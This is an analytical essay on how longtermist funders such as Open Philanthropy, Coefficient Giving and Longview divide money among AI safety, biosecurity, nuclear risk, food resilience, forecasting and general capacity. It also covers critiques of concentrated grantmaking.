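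1. **Protective equipment.** The main example is the elastomeric respirator, a reusable rubber-like mask with replaceable filters. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that he could wear one for six months without changing the filters, that it keeps out 99% of particles, and that it has a shelf life of 20 years.
2. **Hardened buildings.** Propylene glycol, which theatres use in fog machines, damages the membranes of pathogens and dries them out. According to Snyder-Beattie, there is enough of it to treat basically all industrial floor space in the United States around the clock, along with many homes.
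3. **Pathogen-agnostic detection.** Instead of testing for known diseases, researchers look for any organism that is spreading, for example by reading the genetic material in wastewater.
4. **Rapid medical countermeasures.** These are vaccines and drugs that scientists can develop quickly once they know what they are fighting.

The first two can protect people before anyone has identified the pathogen, and a government can prepare them years ahead. The mask would work as well against a natural virus as against an engineered one, so the plan has some of the advantages of broad spending even though it targets one kind of risk.

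The 99% figure describes the equipment. In an emergency, protection would also depend on whether governments had bought enough masks, whether the masks fitted, and whether people wore them for months. A philanthropic funder can pay for testing and for persuading governments, but a national stockpile would probably need public money.

Coefficient's annual reviews give no total for biosecurity, but two dozen biosecurity grants in Open Philanthropy's grants database, several with dates from 2023 to 2025 in their titles, come to about $32 million. Roughly half went to three organisations that work on policy: the Council on Strategic Risks ($6.5 million, partly for fellowships), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience ($5.1 million) and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense ($4.6 million). SecureBio received $4 million for two projects to detect pathogens early and $4 million in general support.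 Three antiviral drug projects received $3.7 million, and a study of far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect air, received about $755,000.

None of the grant titles mentions respirators, and on this evidence the programme has spent more on institutions and people than on the physical defences that Snyder-Beattie describes. But these grants are only part of the portfolio, most probably came before the four-part plan, and some general support may have paid for work on masks.

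Coefficient also supports work on reducing the risk from mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms that scientists might build from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise the bacteria, and the work aims to stop anyone from creating them.

### The last-dollar standard

Open Philanthropy also used biosecurity to help decide which longtermist grants were good enough. Staff asked how much good the last dollar would do if the longtermist side received all the money. Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the EA Forum, listed this question among the things she was working on. A grant that does less good per dollar than the last dollar would isn't worth making, because the funder could keep the money for that last use.

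Cotra said in her interview the same month that staff were fairly confident the global health side could spend the whole fortune on things that seemed good, but less sure about the longtermist side. They therefore looked for a longtermist project that could absorb a great deal of money and whose value seemed robust. They settled on general research to speed up the response to new pathogens, rather than a vaccine for any particular one.

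The estimate came to about $200 trillion per world saved. This is equivalent to $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point reduction in the chance of an existential catastrophe, or $200 million for a one-in-a-million reduction.

If only people alive today count, $200 trillion divided among 8 billion people is $25,000 per life. If each of them has about 40 years left, a year of life costs $625, roughly six times the figure for bednets that Karnofsky used in 2016. The last dollar of longtermist spending does more good than a dollar spent on bednets only for someone who also counts future generations, or who thinks existential risk is easier to reduce than staff assumed.

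Cotra called the estimate a conservative lower bound on what the last dollar could do, and said that AI work at the time looked more cost-effective. She also thought the last dollar spent on AI would do less than the last dollar spent on biosecurity. Both can be true if the first dollars spent on AI do more than those spent on biosecurity and the last ones do less. In that case, money should go to AI until the next AI grant is worse than the best remaining use in biosecurity, and then to biosecurity.

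The lower bound shows that the longtermist side could spend a great deal of money usefully, which is what staff wanted to know, but it is a weak standard for individual grants. If better uses for the last dollar exist, staff who approved every grant that beat $20 billion per 0.01 point would approve too many. To set a good standard, Open Philanthropy would have needed a reliable estimate of the last dollar's actual value, and its estimate rests on guesses about both the chance of an extreme pandemic and how much speeding up research would reduce it.

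### Nuclear weapons

Open Philanthropy left nuclear weapons to other donors from the start. Berger dropped them from his 2014 list because those donors already spent so much on them. That reasoning depended on those donors continuing to spend, but the MacArthur Foundation, long one of the largest, later left the field, which reduced the money available.

Neglectedness can change quickly when a few foundations supply most of a field's funding. By Open Philanthropy's own tests, MacArthur's exit should have made nuclear work a higher priority, because the best remaining grants became easier to find. But an experienced funder's departure may also be a sign that the work was not achieving much. Governments control the weapons, and a think tank can do little when governments do not want to negotiate.

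Longview is the main funder in this group that has tried to fill the gap. In 2025 its nuclear team helped launch the $10 million consortium mentioned earlier and held a summit for philanthropists, including signatories of the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth. Longview sends the reports of its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund directly to donors instead of publishing them, so that it can support confidential or more ambitious projects. That may be sensible for work with officials, but it makes the results harder for others to judge. Giving What We Can is evaluating the fund and should be able to say more in December.

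By comparison, Coefficient spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025 alone. Longtermists can defend a large gap by arguing that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, whereas an AI catastrophe might not. Berger's original reason, that others have nuclear risk covered, is harder to defend.

### Food after a catastrophe

A large nuclear war or volcanic eruption could put enough soot or sulphur into the atmosphere to dim the sun for years, and far more people might die from failed harvests than from the event itself. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) studies how to feed people in those conditions, for example with seaweed or with sugar made from plant fibre. The same preparation would help after several disasters, including an asteroid impact, so a funder doesn't need to know which is most likely.

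This is a good argument for spreading, but longtermist funders have given the subject little money. When Open Philanthropy's staff looked into it in 2015, they found no agreement on which projects were promising. One of the two dozen biosecurity grants gave $30,000 to a company called Synonym Bio for food production research.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has supported ALLFED, which works on food resilience, but the fund's money has moved towards AI. In 2025 all catastrophic risks other than AI and biosecurity shared less than $342,000. Under the fund's S-process, a field like food resilience can lose most of its support because each recommender prefers other grants, without any funder deciding against it or giving a reason.

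### If AI makes the other risks worse

People who favor putting AI first can accept all this and reply that AI is raising the other risks. A capable model might help a terrorist design a pathogen, or upset the balance between nuclear powers. If so, making AI safe would reduce several risks at once.

For biosecurity, the premise is plausible but the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic over some period is 2% without AI, and AI doubles it to 4%. Perfect safeguards on AI models would bring it back to 2%, and so would a programme of masks and building defences that halved the danger from any pandemic. Without AI's contribution, the same programme would have cut the chance only from 2% to 1%. AI has therefore doubled the programme's value, which is a reason to spend more on it.

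AI safeguards have to work in every sufficiently capable model, including those whose developers take little care, and physical defences such as masks still work after a safeguard has failed. Safeguards would still be the better buy if they cost much less than physical defences, or if AI accounted for nearly all of the risk.

The reply is weaker for nuclear weapons, because much of the danger comes from wars and false alarms that could happen without AI, and it doesn't apply to volcanoes. Another version of the argument is that a safe and powerful AI could solve the remaining problems later, so working on them now would be wasteful. But such an AI could help only with catastrophes that happen after it exists.

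The Transformative AI Fund backs biosecurity and nuclear work only where AI is involved. Its staff explained this rule by citing fewer opportunities and their own limited expertise, so it is weak evidence that funders accept the AI-first reply that AI drives the other risks. The rule would also be a strange way to act on that belief, since it would allow a study of whether chatbots help people make pathogens but exclude respirators that would protect people from those pathogens.

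For a single fund with about $1 million, the rule is still reasonable. Its staff are unlikely to judge a respirator project as well as Snyder-Beattie's team, and they can leave that work to him and nuclear policy to Longview's four grantmakers. But none of the funders described so far appears to have a comparable team for feeding people after a volcanic eruption, so if each funds only what it knows best, that work has no obvious funder.

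## The case for funding general capacity

Funders could hire a specialist for every risk, or they could pay for general capacity, which would be useful whichever risk turned out to matter. Supporters of general capacity think funders know too little to choose well between risks, so some of the money should go to things that help in most cases.

Suppose, for illustration, that one of five risks will prove decisive and a funder thinks them equally likely. A grant aimed at the right risk does 10 units of good, and a grant aimed at any other does nothing. A grant for general capacity does 3 units whichever risk is decisive. A targeted grant does 2 units on average, so the general grant is better. If the funder becomes 50% sure that AI is the decisive risk, a grant for AI work does 5 units on average and is better than the general grant. The break-even point is 30%, the good done by the general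 grant divided by the good done by a well-aimed one.

So people can disagree about general capacity because they differ on how likely AI is to be the main danger, or on how much value a grant loses by being general. Nobody has a good estimate of that loss. The example also leaves out diminishing returns. A funder who has already paid for the best AI work may find general capacity the better use of the next dollar even at 50%.

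Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020) gives an example of the value of having experts ready. When the Soviet Union began to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force on keeping them out of the wrong hands. Carnegie's president arranged for the task force's experts to brief senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar, who introduced a bill later that year to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle the weapons. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

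Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology can greatly reduce a catastrophic risk. The story also supports funding knowledge before anyone knows exactly how it will be used. But the people who briefed the senators were experts on nuclear weapons, so it supports funding risk-specific capacity more strongly than general capacity.

### Not knowing which plan will work

Funders who are confident that AI is the main danger can still use the argument, because they may not know what to do about it. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance (the norms, laws and institutions that affect how AI turns out for society), was in this position. He wanted to support intermediate goals, meaning nearer-term changes that would make a good outcome from transformative AI more likely, but found it hard to tell which changes would do that.

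Staff didn't know whether achieving some goals would do good or harm, which Muehlhauser called sign uncertainty. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe or give an advantage to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might leave less time to prepare safeguards, but it might also bring economic growth that makes politics less of a fight over fixed resources.

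Sign uncertainty can sharply reduce the value of a grant. In his example, a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, for an average of 40 units at $25,000 each. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the average falls to 10 units and the cost per unit rises to $100,000, even though the grant is as likely to succeed as before.

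Muehlhauser therefore put much of the money into things that would help with whichever policy turned out best:

- research on how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing, for example at the research group GovAI;
- scholarships, career advice, professional networks and new institutions;
- training and advice for governments, including the Wilson Center's seminars for congressional staff.

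He also backed a few goals, such as better methods for checking that advanced systems are reliable, but he had no firm list because his team's expectations were still changing.

A year later, in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he gave the problem the name that funders still use. He wrote that one bottleneck on his grantmaking was that "we lack the strategic clarity and forecasting ability" to know which goals were worth pursuing. Strategic clarity means understanding a problem well enough to choose what to aim for. Another bottleneck was that very few people sympathised with longtermism, and fewer still had the skills for this work. Most of the grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, did not share that outlook.

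Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* describes the early years in much the same way and says that few interventions were obvious when the field was new. That uncertainty has continued. In 2026, Berger preferred AI work that is "robustly good across many different futures," which is Muehlhauser's reasoning applied to a much larger budget. In the same letter, he warned against funders who think they have all the answers and treat grantees like subcontractors. He saw value in funding any opportunity that clears the bar, because it keeps a funder open to grantees who know their field better, but he wanted staff to balance this with more ambitious goals of their own. He also saw a need for researchers who could turn a good theoretical paper on AI strategy into a funding plan.

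Work such as an AI safety course is useful whether AI causes harm through misuse or by accident, but it may be useless in a pandemic. So a funder can consistently accept the argument for flexibility when choosing among plans and reject it when choosing among risks, if it is much more confident that AI matters than about what to do about it.

Funding general capacity can also do harm. Some of the people a funder trains will join companies that are speeding AI up, and a larger field may draw attention to the technology itself. Paying for people instead of policies makes it harder to see the uncertainty about whether a grant does more good than harm, because other people make the harmful choices later.

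### What the money bought

The general capacity Open Philanthropy funded was mostly people. Through the capacity-building programme described earlier, it looked for people who could become what it called "helpful partners, critics, and grantees". In 2024 it offered money for career changes, new university courses, projects aimed at young people, and translations of online material about AI safety, catastrophic risks and effective altruism. Translated material about catastrophic risk in general is useful to readers who go into biosecurity as well as those who go into AI.

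Funders also paid for institutions. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford, studied AI, engineered pandemics and how to compare such dangers. Oxford closed it in April 2024, after years of friction with the philosophy faculty, which had stopped it from hiring and raising money. Donors were willing to support the institute but could not save it, so its closure is weak evidence of what they thought of general research.

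Forecasting was the third large area of funding. Forecasters estimate the odds of future events as numbers and later check them against what happened. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund paid for platforms, research on methods, tournaments and projects to bring forecasts into important decisions. Its staff reasoned that officials often rely on intuition or on vague words such as "probably", which makes it hard to learn from mistakes or to know whose predictions to trust. A method that fixed this would help with nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI. If funders lack strategic clarity, it could also help them decide which risks to fund work on.

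### What drew people into the work

The best evidence on community building comes from a survey that Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020, which Eli Rose describes in *Introduction & Takeaways*. He and Claire Zabel wanted to know what had helped people into longtermist work so they could make better grants.

The survey covered people recommended by well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and community building, so it was not a sample of the whole movement. The advisers were asked to recommend people with promising careers, preferably ones who had become known since mid-2017. Of the 242 people invited, 217 (about 90%) replied. Each received $200 for answering, which probably took around three hours. Respondents told their life stories, said what had most increased the good they expected to do, and answered questions about 34 named organisations,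 authors, groups and websites.

Rose and Zabel then weighted each respondent's answers by advisers' guesses of how much good that person's career would do, so one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with a weight of 50. Rose found this uncomfortable and stressed that the weights were rough guesses.

The respondents' credit divided roughly as follows. The last column comes from a single question about the few largest influences on each person.

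| Influence | Share among the 34 named items | Share when individuals count too |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 60–70% | 40% |
| Books, blog posts and other content | 20–30% | 15% |
| Groups and discussion sites | 10–20% | 10% |
| Conversations with particular people | not included | 30% |

Before the survey, Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts mattered more than 100 times as much as the rest. Rose found a much flatter distribution, though the differences were still large. The strongest performers on several measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. University groups accounted for 65–75% of the credit given to groups, and those at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard for 40–55%.

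None of the top three organisations focused on a single risk. Many people now working on AI safety entered the field through organisations open to several causes, which is a good argument for funding such organisations even if AI is the main danger. The argument is not conclusive, because there were few other ways into the field at the time. MATS had only just begun, and a student who discovers AI safety today might go straight to an AI safety course.

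The flat distribution is a reason to support many community-building projects instead of just one. The 30% for conversations is harder to act on, because a funder can pay for a conference where such conversations happen but can't easily supply more people like the ones who made the difference.

The survey has serious limits, most of which Rose described. Nearly all the respondents were success stories, so the survey misses people whom the movement put off. Some of the advisers worked at organisations on the list. Most of the influences date from 2015 to 2018, and the researchers did no significance testing. A commenter noted that each person rated many items, which makes the data more precise than 217 replies would suggest. But the larger problem is that nobody knows what these people would have done without those influences. For example, a student who credits a university group might have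 read the same books without it.

The survey also suggests that general outreach is slow. Respondents first heard of these ideas at an average age of 20, and Rose thought two to four years often passed before they were involved enough for advisers to recommend them. A funder who expects transformative AI by 2030 would get little from a student who joins a group this autumn. Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published an equally detailed later round, so there is no comparable evidence on how people have entered the field since AI became a mainstream subject.

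### General bodies turn to AI

Over the last few years, both money and organisations have moved away from general work. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several smaller areas. Moskovitz explained that every area used up his and Tuna's attention and reputation as well as their money, and Open Philanthropy's staff began looking for other donors to take on some of the work. This is a serious problem for general capacity, because its benefits are remote and hard to explain to a sceptical journalist, as the purchase of Wytham Abbey had shown.

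In 2025 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well, because its staff thought such systems might come within a few years. It kept its older advice on other problems online. A grant to 80,000 Hours that funded general capacity in 2020 would now mostly fund capacity for AI, even if the amount and the label were the same. 80,000 Hours was among the most influential organisations in Rose's survey, so its change of focus affects more people than most grants would.

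The change made fundraising harder for smaller groups. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) makes software for estimating uncertain quantities. In *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, one of its team wrote that most funders in the movement now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk. The FTX Future Fund, which had broad interests, and Coefficient's Forecasting Fund had both been keen on QURI's kind of work, but both closed fairly quickly. The Long-Term Future Fund had also drifted towards AI, so such groups had few places left to apply.

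### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving closed its Forecasting Fund suddenly. Its *Request for Proposals* offered $8 million to $10 million for AI tools that help people forecast and reason well, with applications due by 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient announced that it was winding down the fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March. Coefficient gave no reason in either notice.

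Although its forecasting fund has closed, Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, such as the one for transformative AI. Open Philanthropy had already used its AI budget to give $100,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a test of how well language models forecast. Eleven days before the fund closed, CSDE's *Funding for Programs and Events on Global Catastrophic Risk* (2026), a notice from a University of Washington research centre, listed forecasting among the topics of an open Coefficient call.

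Some people did lose funding. The forecaster Nuño Sempere wrote in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that a grant connected with his newsletter would not be renewed. According to a commenter on the EA Forum, Coefficient's forecasting fund granted $15.9 million in 2025, under 2% of Coefficient's total giving that year. One critic of forecasting grants expects Coefficient to spend at least $5 million a year on them in 2026 and 2027. A fall to $5 million would be a cut of about two thirds, but the actual size is unknown because Coefficient has published no total for 2026.

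The more lasting change may be in which kinds of forecasting get funded. A proposal to forecast AI progress can compete well in an AI fund, but a proposal to help a health ministry forecast epidemics, or to improve forecasting methods in general, has to persuade grantmakers whose job is to reduce one particular risk.

The critic, once the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argued against this spending in *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*. By the critic's count, effective altruist funders had spent close to $100 million, and in the critic's view they had started with a tool they liked and then looked for problems it could solve. The critic accepted that a few early grants made sense as long shots, but argued that hits-based giving also requires a funder to stop when no hits arrive. The critic saw no list of better decisions from forecasting to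 compare with the cage-free hens and AI laws that campaigners can point to, and suspected that funders kept giving because making predictions had become part of the movement's culture.

People who work on forecasting replied in the comments. A representative of the Swift Centre said it had not received the millions the critic listed, and that most of its income came from clients. That casts doubt on the $100 million figure, though it is probably not far off, since the Forecasting Research Institute alone had received tens of millions. The representative agreed that funders had spent too much on platforms and research, and thought they should have paid for work with decision-makers, such as the Centre's own advice to a British minister's team.

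The head of the Forecasting Research Institute said its work had influenced AI companies' safety policies and American national security officials, but that most of the details were confidential. In one case that can be named, participants in a forecasting tournament run by the institute predicted that AI systems would soon exhaust most existing tests, which helped prompt Coefficient's call for better ones. The head also conceded that both experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, had often underestimated AI progress.

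That concession is awkward for anyone who wants to use forecasts to decide how to divide the money. In the institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. Someone worried about AI can treat this figure as proof that forecasting fails on the most important question, while someone less worried can treat it as the independent check that AI-first funders need. The forecasts can't settle this disagreement until more of them have come due, and a forecast about extinction can never be shown to be right in time to be useful.

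The most useful reply came from a grantmaker at Founders Pledge, who accepted that enthusiasm for forecasting had exceeded the evidence but thought it too early to judge. He doubted that any important institution would act differently on a 65% forecast than on a 63% one, so he saw little point in paying for more precision. In his view, forecasting helps because the process makes people ask clear questions, discuss their disagreements openly and revise their views as events unfold. On this view, a funder should pay to make forecasting a habit in particular institutions and spend less on platforms.

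The critic's objection applies to more than forecasting. Most general capacity helps other people decide or act better, so a funder who insists on visible results will cut it first. Direct work on AI safety has the same problem, but it is meant to prevent a specific catastrophe.

### Democratic institutions

Public institutions have the broadest use, because courts, legislatures and government agencies would have to respond to almost any catastrophe. A case for general capacity ought to include them. Karnofsky's 2018 plan mentioned better government decision-making among the aims of the long-termist half.

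This September, Smith described to Berger a criticism of Silicon Valley's "rationalist" philanthropy. According to the criticism, a functioning American democracy made this philanthropy possible, but that democracy may be falling apart, and funders such as Coefficient are not investing in it. Berger answered that Coefficient does spend on this, though he gave no figure. He said it does not spend more partly because the problem is "not as neglected" as some problems elsewhere in the world, which have much less civil society and support behind them.

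This is the ordinary neglectedness test, and it is a reasonable first answer. Many wealthy Americans care about American politics, but few have thought about elastomeric respirators. Berger also told Smith that philanthropy is best suited to causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters or market behind them. American democracy has far more natural supporters than future generations or farm animals.

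But the total spent on a cause is only a rough guide to what the next dollar would do. Much American political money goes to winning elections, and a donor might still find neglected work on, say, making emergency agencies more competent. Coefficient also weighs importance and tractability, so Berger would have to argue that American institutions matter less than his other causes, or that his staff could do little to help them. He could probably make a good case for the second. If one party saw the work as hostile, Coefficient's grantees might lose the access they need on pandemics and AI. But he did not make that argument to Smith.

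Coefficient already funds something close to public capacity in AI. Berger said government AI safety institutes had struggled to keep their staff, and that philanthropists could fund technical expertise before governments were ready to regulate. Regulators could later hire the people who had built that expertise.

### Growth, in another budget

Coefficient also funds broad progress outside its catastrophic-risk budget. Its $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund, led by Matt Clancy, is the housing and innovation fund mentioned earlier. Berger wrote that he was glad the organisation was "(finally)" doing more to speed up economic growth.

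He had helped start the housing work himself in the 2010s, when many economists thought zoning rules made homes expensive but almost nobody was campaigning to change them. A few small grants to Californian groups and a conference were enough to make Open Philanthropy the movement's largest funder. Its grantees have since led successful campaigns for new housing laws in New York and California. Unlike the housing grants, grants for general capacity on catastrophic risk rarely produce results that the funder can check.

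Faster growth and better-run cities might leave people better able to handle whatever comes, as Karnofsky argued in 2013. On that view, the Abundance and Growth Fund serves some of the same purpose as broad longtermist spending. But it competes for money with other work on present-day welfare, so expanding it does not make up for a smaller budget for general work on catastrophic risk. A researcher who studies how to respond to unforeseen disasters would have as much trouble getting a grant from it as from a fund for AI safety.

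## The objection that too few people decide

Someone could think AI deserves most of the money and still object to who makes that decision. Most of the money Coefficient Giving has granted came from one couple, and a few dozen grantmakers there and at some smaller funders choose the projects. Critics say these people's opinions also shape what researchers in the field study and what they feel able to say.

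### What the critics claim and want

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp made the scholarly version of this argument while working in the field, she at the Future of Humanity Institute and he at a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), they argued that the study of existential risk was not yet fit for purpose and might even increase harm. They traced much of the trouble to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines a strong form of longtermism with total utilitarianism, on which a larger number of happy lives is always better, and transhumanism, which sees value in people becoming something more than human. On this approach, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would count as an existential catastrophe.

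Few people hold all these beliefs. In the version published as a book chapter, Cremer and Kemp (2024) cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, only some of whom are total utilitarians. They point out that Karnofsky's essays on "the most important century" closely echo the approach. By their count, Open Philanthropy had by December 2021 given $196 million for AI risk, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on catastrophic risk, so about 59% of the total went to AI risk.

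These facts show that the main funder and much of the field shared an outlook, but not that the money caused it, since the field could have persuaded the funder. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study how catastrophes happen separately from which futures are desirable, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to approve policies meant to reduce the risks. In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post about publishing the paper, Cremer also asked the movement to break up its big funders.

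About ten anonymous members of the effective altruism movement, most of whom worked on existential risk, published *Doing EA Better* in January 2023. They wrote most of it before FTX collapsed. They argued that almost every organisation in the movement had started or grown with Open Philanthropy's money, and that many of the other grantmakers depended on it too. Applicants whom Open Philanthropy rejected therefore had few independent funders to try.

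The group also described a revolving door. Muehlhauser left his post as director of MIRI to join Open Philanthropy in 2015, and less than two years later MIRI received $500,000 from his new employer. Its total from Open Philanthropy had since passed $14 million. Six of Open Philanthropy's staff, about a tenth, had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. The group accused none of these people of wrongdoing. Their proposals included:

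- splitting the big funders into smaller independent ones within three years;
- having each institution halve its reliance on effective altruist funders and technology billionaires within five years;
- drawing lots among proposals that pass a basic check;
- setting up a foundation to investigate the movement's own institutions.

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) is more about the research culture than the grantmaking. Ahmed and colleagues describe AI safety as an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They examine web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and argue that recruitment and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read *Superintelligence* in a university group, take a job building language models and then follow safety research on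 the same forums that recruited her. In their account, the FTX Future Fund's grants enlarged the community and increased its influence on outsiders.

They ask people to understand this culture before judging its claims, and they say less about the role of money. But communities also pass on true beliefs this way. Most people learn about vaccines from teachers and colleagues who already agree with one another, so describing how a belief spreads doesn't show whether it is correct.

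### How funding could produce agreement

Together, the critics' arguments suggest a process with four steps:

1. One funder supplies much of a field's money.
2. Researchers who need grants guess what the funder believes and avoid proposing work that contradicts it.
3. People who disagree openly lose money, jobs or friends, so others keep quiet or leave.
4. Observers, including the funder, see that most specialists agree and take this as evidence that the view is right.

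Suppose 60 of 100 researchers think AI is the greatest risk and 40 doubt it. If 10 of the doubters leave the field and 15 say nothing, the funder hears from 60 researchers who think so and 15 who doubt it. Support then appears to be 80%, although nobody has changed their mind.

The concentration of money is well documented, and it persists even with several new large funders. One volunteer's estimates suggest that Coefficient would account for about 57% of AI safety spending in 2026 among the six funders discussed earlier.

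Some critics also say that people try to anticipate funders' views. Senior scholars told Cremer and Kemp privately that criticising the movement's central figures would make it impossible to get money from funders such as Open Philanthropy, and some tried to stop the paper from being published. The anonymous group wrote that it would be rational to drop any idea that funders might read as a deep criticism. But all of these accounts come from people with a grievance, and nobody has counted how many applicants have changed or abandoned a proposal.

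Cremer and Kemp clearly suffered for disagreeing openly. Their paper went through 28 versions and more than 20 reviewers, and Cremer wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. These losses involved colleagues rather than funders. On whether funders would punish critics, she wrote, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

Funders answered in the comments under Cremer's post. One grantmaker promised not to hold such criticism against anyone, another person wrote that whoever had warned the pair "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy", and the head of EA Funds offered to pay for critiques. The anonymous group that posts as ConcernedEAs later said its members would probably stay anonymous until someone sent "costly signals" that criticism was safe. That is a fair request, because a funder commits more by giving a grant to a hostile researcher than by making a promise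 in a comment.

Critics may also go without money because their arguments are weak. A commenter on *EA is very open to some kinds of critique*, a post drawn from the group's essay, took this view and could not think of any movement that would enthusiastically fund people who call it morally corrupt. Both explanations predict that few radical critics get grants, so telling them apart would require reading rejected applications alongside the reviewers' reasons. Muehlhauser reported that most of his AI governance grants had gone to people who, as far as he knew, did not share his longtermism, which is some evidence against the critics.

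A pseudonymous entry in a contest for criticism of the movement warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. The writer feared for their career, and the entry won nothing, though the movement would have done well to listen. This one case doesn't show that most of the ignored warnings were good.

The objection's last step, that funders read agreement as evidence, cannot explain why Open Philanthropy first chose AI. Karnofsky decided by early 2015 that no hidden counterarguments existed, before Open Philanthropy had made a grant in the field, so its money could not have produced the agreement that persuaded him. The objection is more serious for later agreement. Tuna told Stanford PACS that a big part of managing uncertainty is trusting expert grantmakers because they are closest to the work, but many of the specialists those grantmakers talk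 to depend on Coefficient for money. Berger's change of mind is less open to this objection, since he relied mainly on what AI systems could do.

The anonymous group also accused the movement of choosing its experts selectively. It wrote that people cite Stuart Russell's warnings about AI but ignore warnings of climate catastrophe from scientists of similar standing, such as Johan Rockström. If so, agreement among the chosen experts would be weak evidence even if nobody felt any pressure.

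Outside reviewers could correct for some of this. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about AI built their own intellectual ecosystem, avoiding academia's drawbacks but perhaps losing some of its strengths. One such strength is that a university reviewer is less likely to depend on the same funder as the author.

### The replies

The simplest reply is that funding became concentrated because other donors stayed away. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of no large private funder of AI safety except Musk. *Decision-making and decentralisation in EA*, by someone who was also trying to recruit new donors, calls the greater centralisation after about 2015 a good thing at the time. This reply answers the suggestion that Open Philanthropy took over the field, but a researcher with only one possible funder is no freer to disagree with that funder. It does suggest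 that finding more donors would be better than splitting up Open Philanthropy.

Splitting up a big funder might also disappoint people who ask for it if they want less money to go to AI. The FTX Future Fund let outsiders choose some of its grants. The anonymous group thought this was a step in the right direction, but complained that the fund had picked people who mostly shared its own views. Yet these outsiders favoured AI far more than the fund's own staff did.

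*Issues with centralised grantmaking* makes a milder argument that doesn't depend on pressure or bias. No grantmaker can spot every project worth funding, so more funders should look at each application. If one grantmaker misses 30% of the good projects and a second, judging independently, also misses 30%, both will miss only 9%. If the two think alike, the second adds much less. Lightcone Commons gives some projects this second look by importing applications from the Long-Term Future Fund.

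A stronger reply is that small groups of experts are better than committees at backing unusual ideas. Berger told Smith that Open Philanthropy became interested in AI when it "seemed a lot weirder", and a representative panel in 2015 would probably have chosen a different cause. Tuna sees freedom from voters and shareholders as one of philanthropy's main advantages, though she admits it means "constantly making decisions you can't fully defend yet".

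Cremer and Kemp disagree, citing a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page that a diverse group of problem-solvers can be more accurate than a less diverse group whose members are individually better. But Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone can recognise a better answer once somebody finds it, which grantmakers trying to prevent extinction rarely can. Cremer and Kemp also cite citizens' assemblies on climate change, which recommended widespread changes in policy. This example supports public control over dangerous policies better than it supports a public vote on research grants.

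Neither side has tested its view on grants. According to *Doing EA Better*, there is no good information on how well grantmakers predict which projects will succeed. Cremer proposed giving small sums to groups that decide in different ways, and asking random samples of members to judge an existing committee's decisions. The anonymous group said the movement's leaders had rejected even small experiments like these with little explanation. Rejecting them is hard to justify, because a trial with a few hundred thousand dollars would cost little and could prove either side wrong.

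Other critics of the reformers point out that the money belongs to the donors. *The EA community does not own its donors' money* accepts more community input into EA Funds, which pools donations from the movement, but describes the demand that rich donors hand over large shares of their wealth as much more aggressive. It also raises the possibility that donors would refuse. The reformers have little leverage, since a donor who dislikes the terms can give elsewhere.

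Coefficient can also point out that it no longer spends only Tuna and Moskovitz's money, since other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025. But the same staff still judge the projects. The $200 million figure also covers every cause, so other donors' share of Coefficient's AI funding could be much smaller than their share of its overall funding.

### Donors with AI wealth

Smith reports that Anthropic and OpenAI plan to sell shares to the public this year. If they do, many of their employees could become large donors. This would help a researcher who disagrees with Coefficient, provided some of the new donors decide independently what to fund. It would also make the field less vulnerable to one couple's decision to stop funding an area, as Good Ventures did with several in 2024.

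But new donors often want advice, and much of it will come from people already in the field. If many donors follow the same adviser, that adviser's opinion decides where all their money goes. Smith expects the two main channels for the money to be Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic executives, and the OpenAI Foundation, which hired Jacob Trefethen away from Coefficient to lead its work on AI for preventing and treating disease. Berger said that the two organisations overlap in the areas they choose and compare notes. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, which explains the closure of the Long-Term Future Fund, reports that the managers regularly advise new funds.

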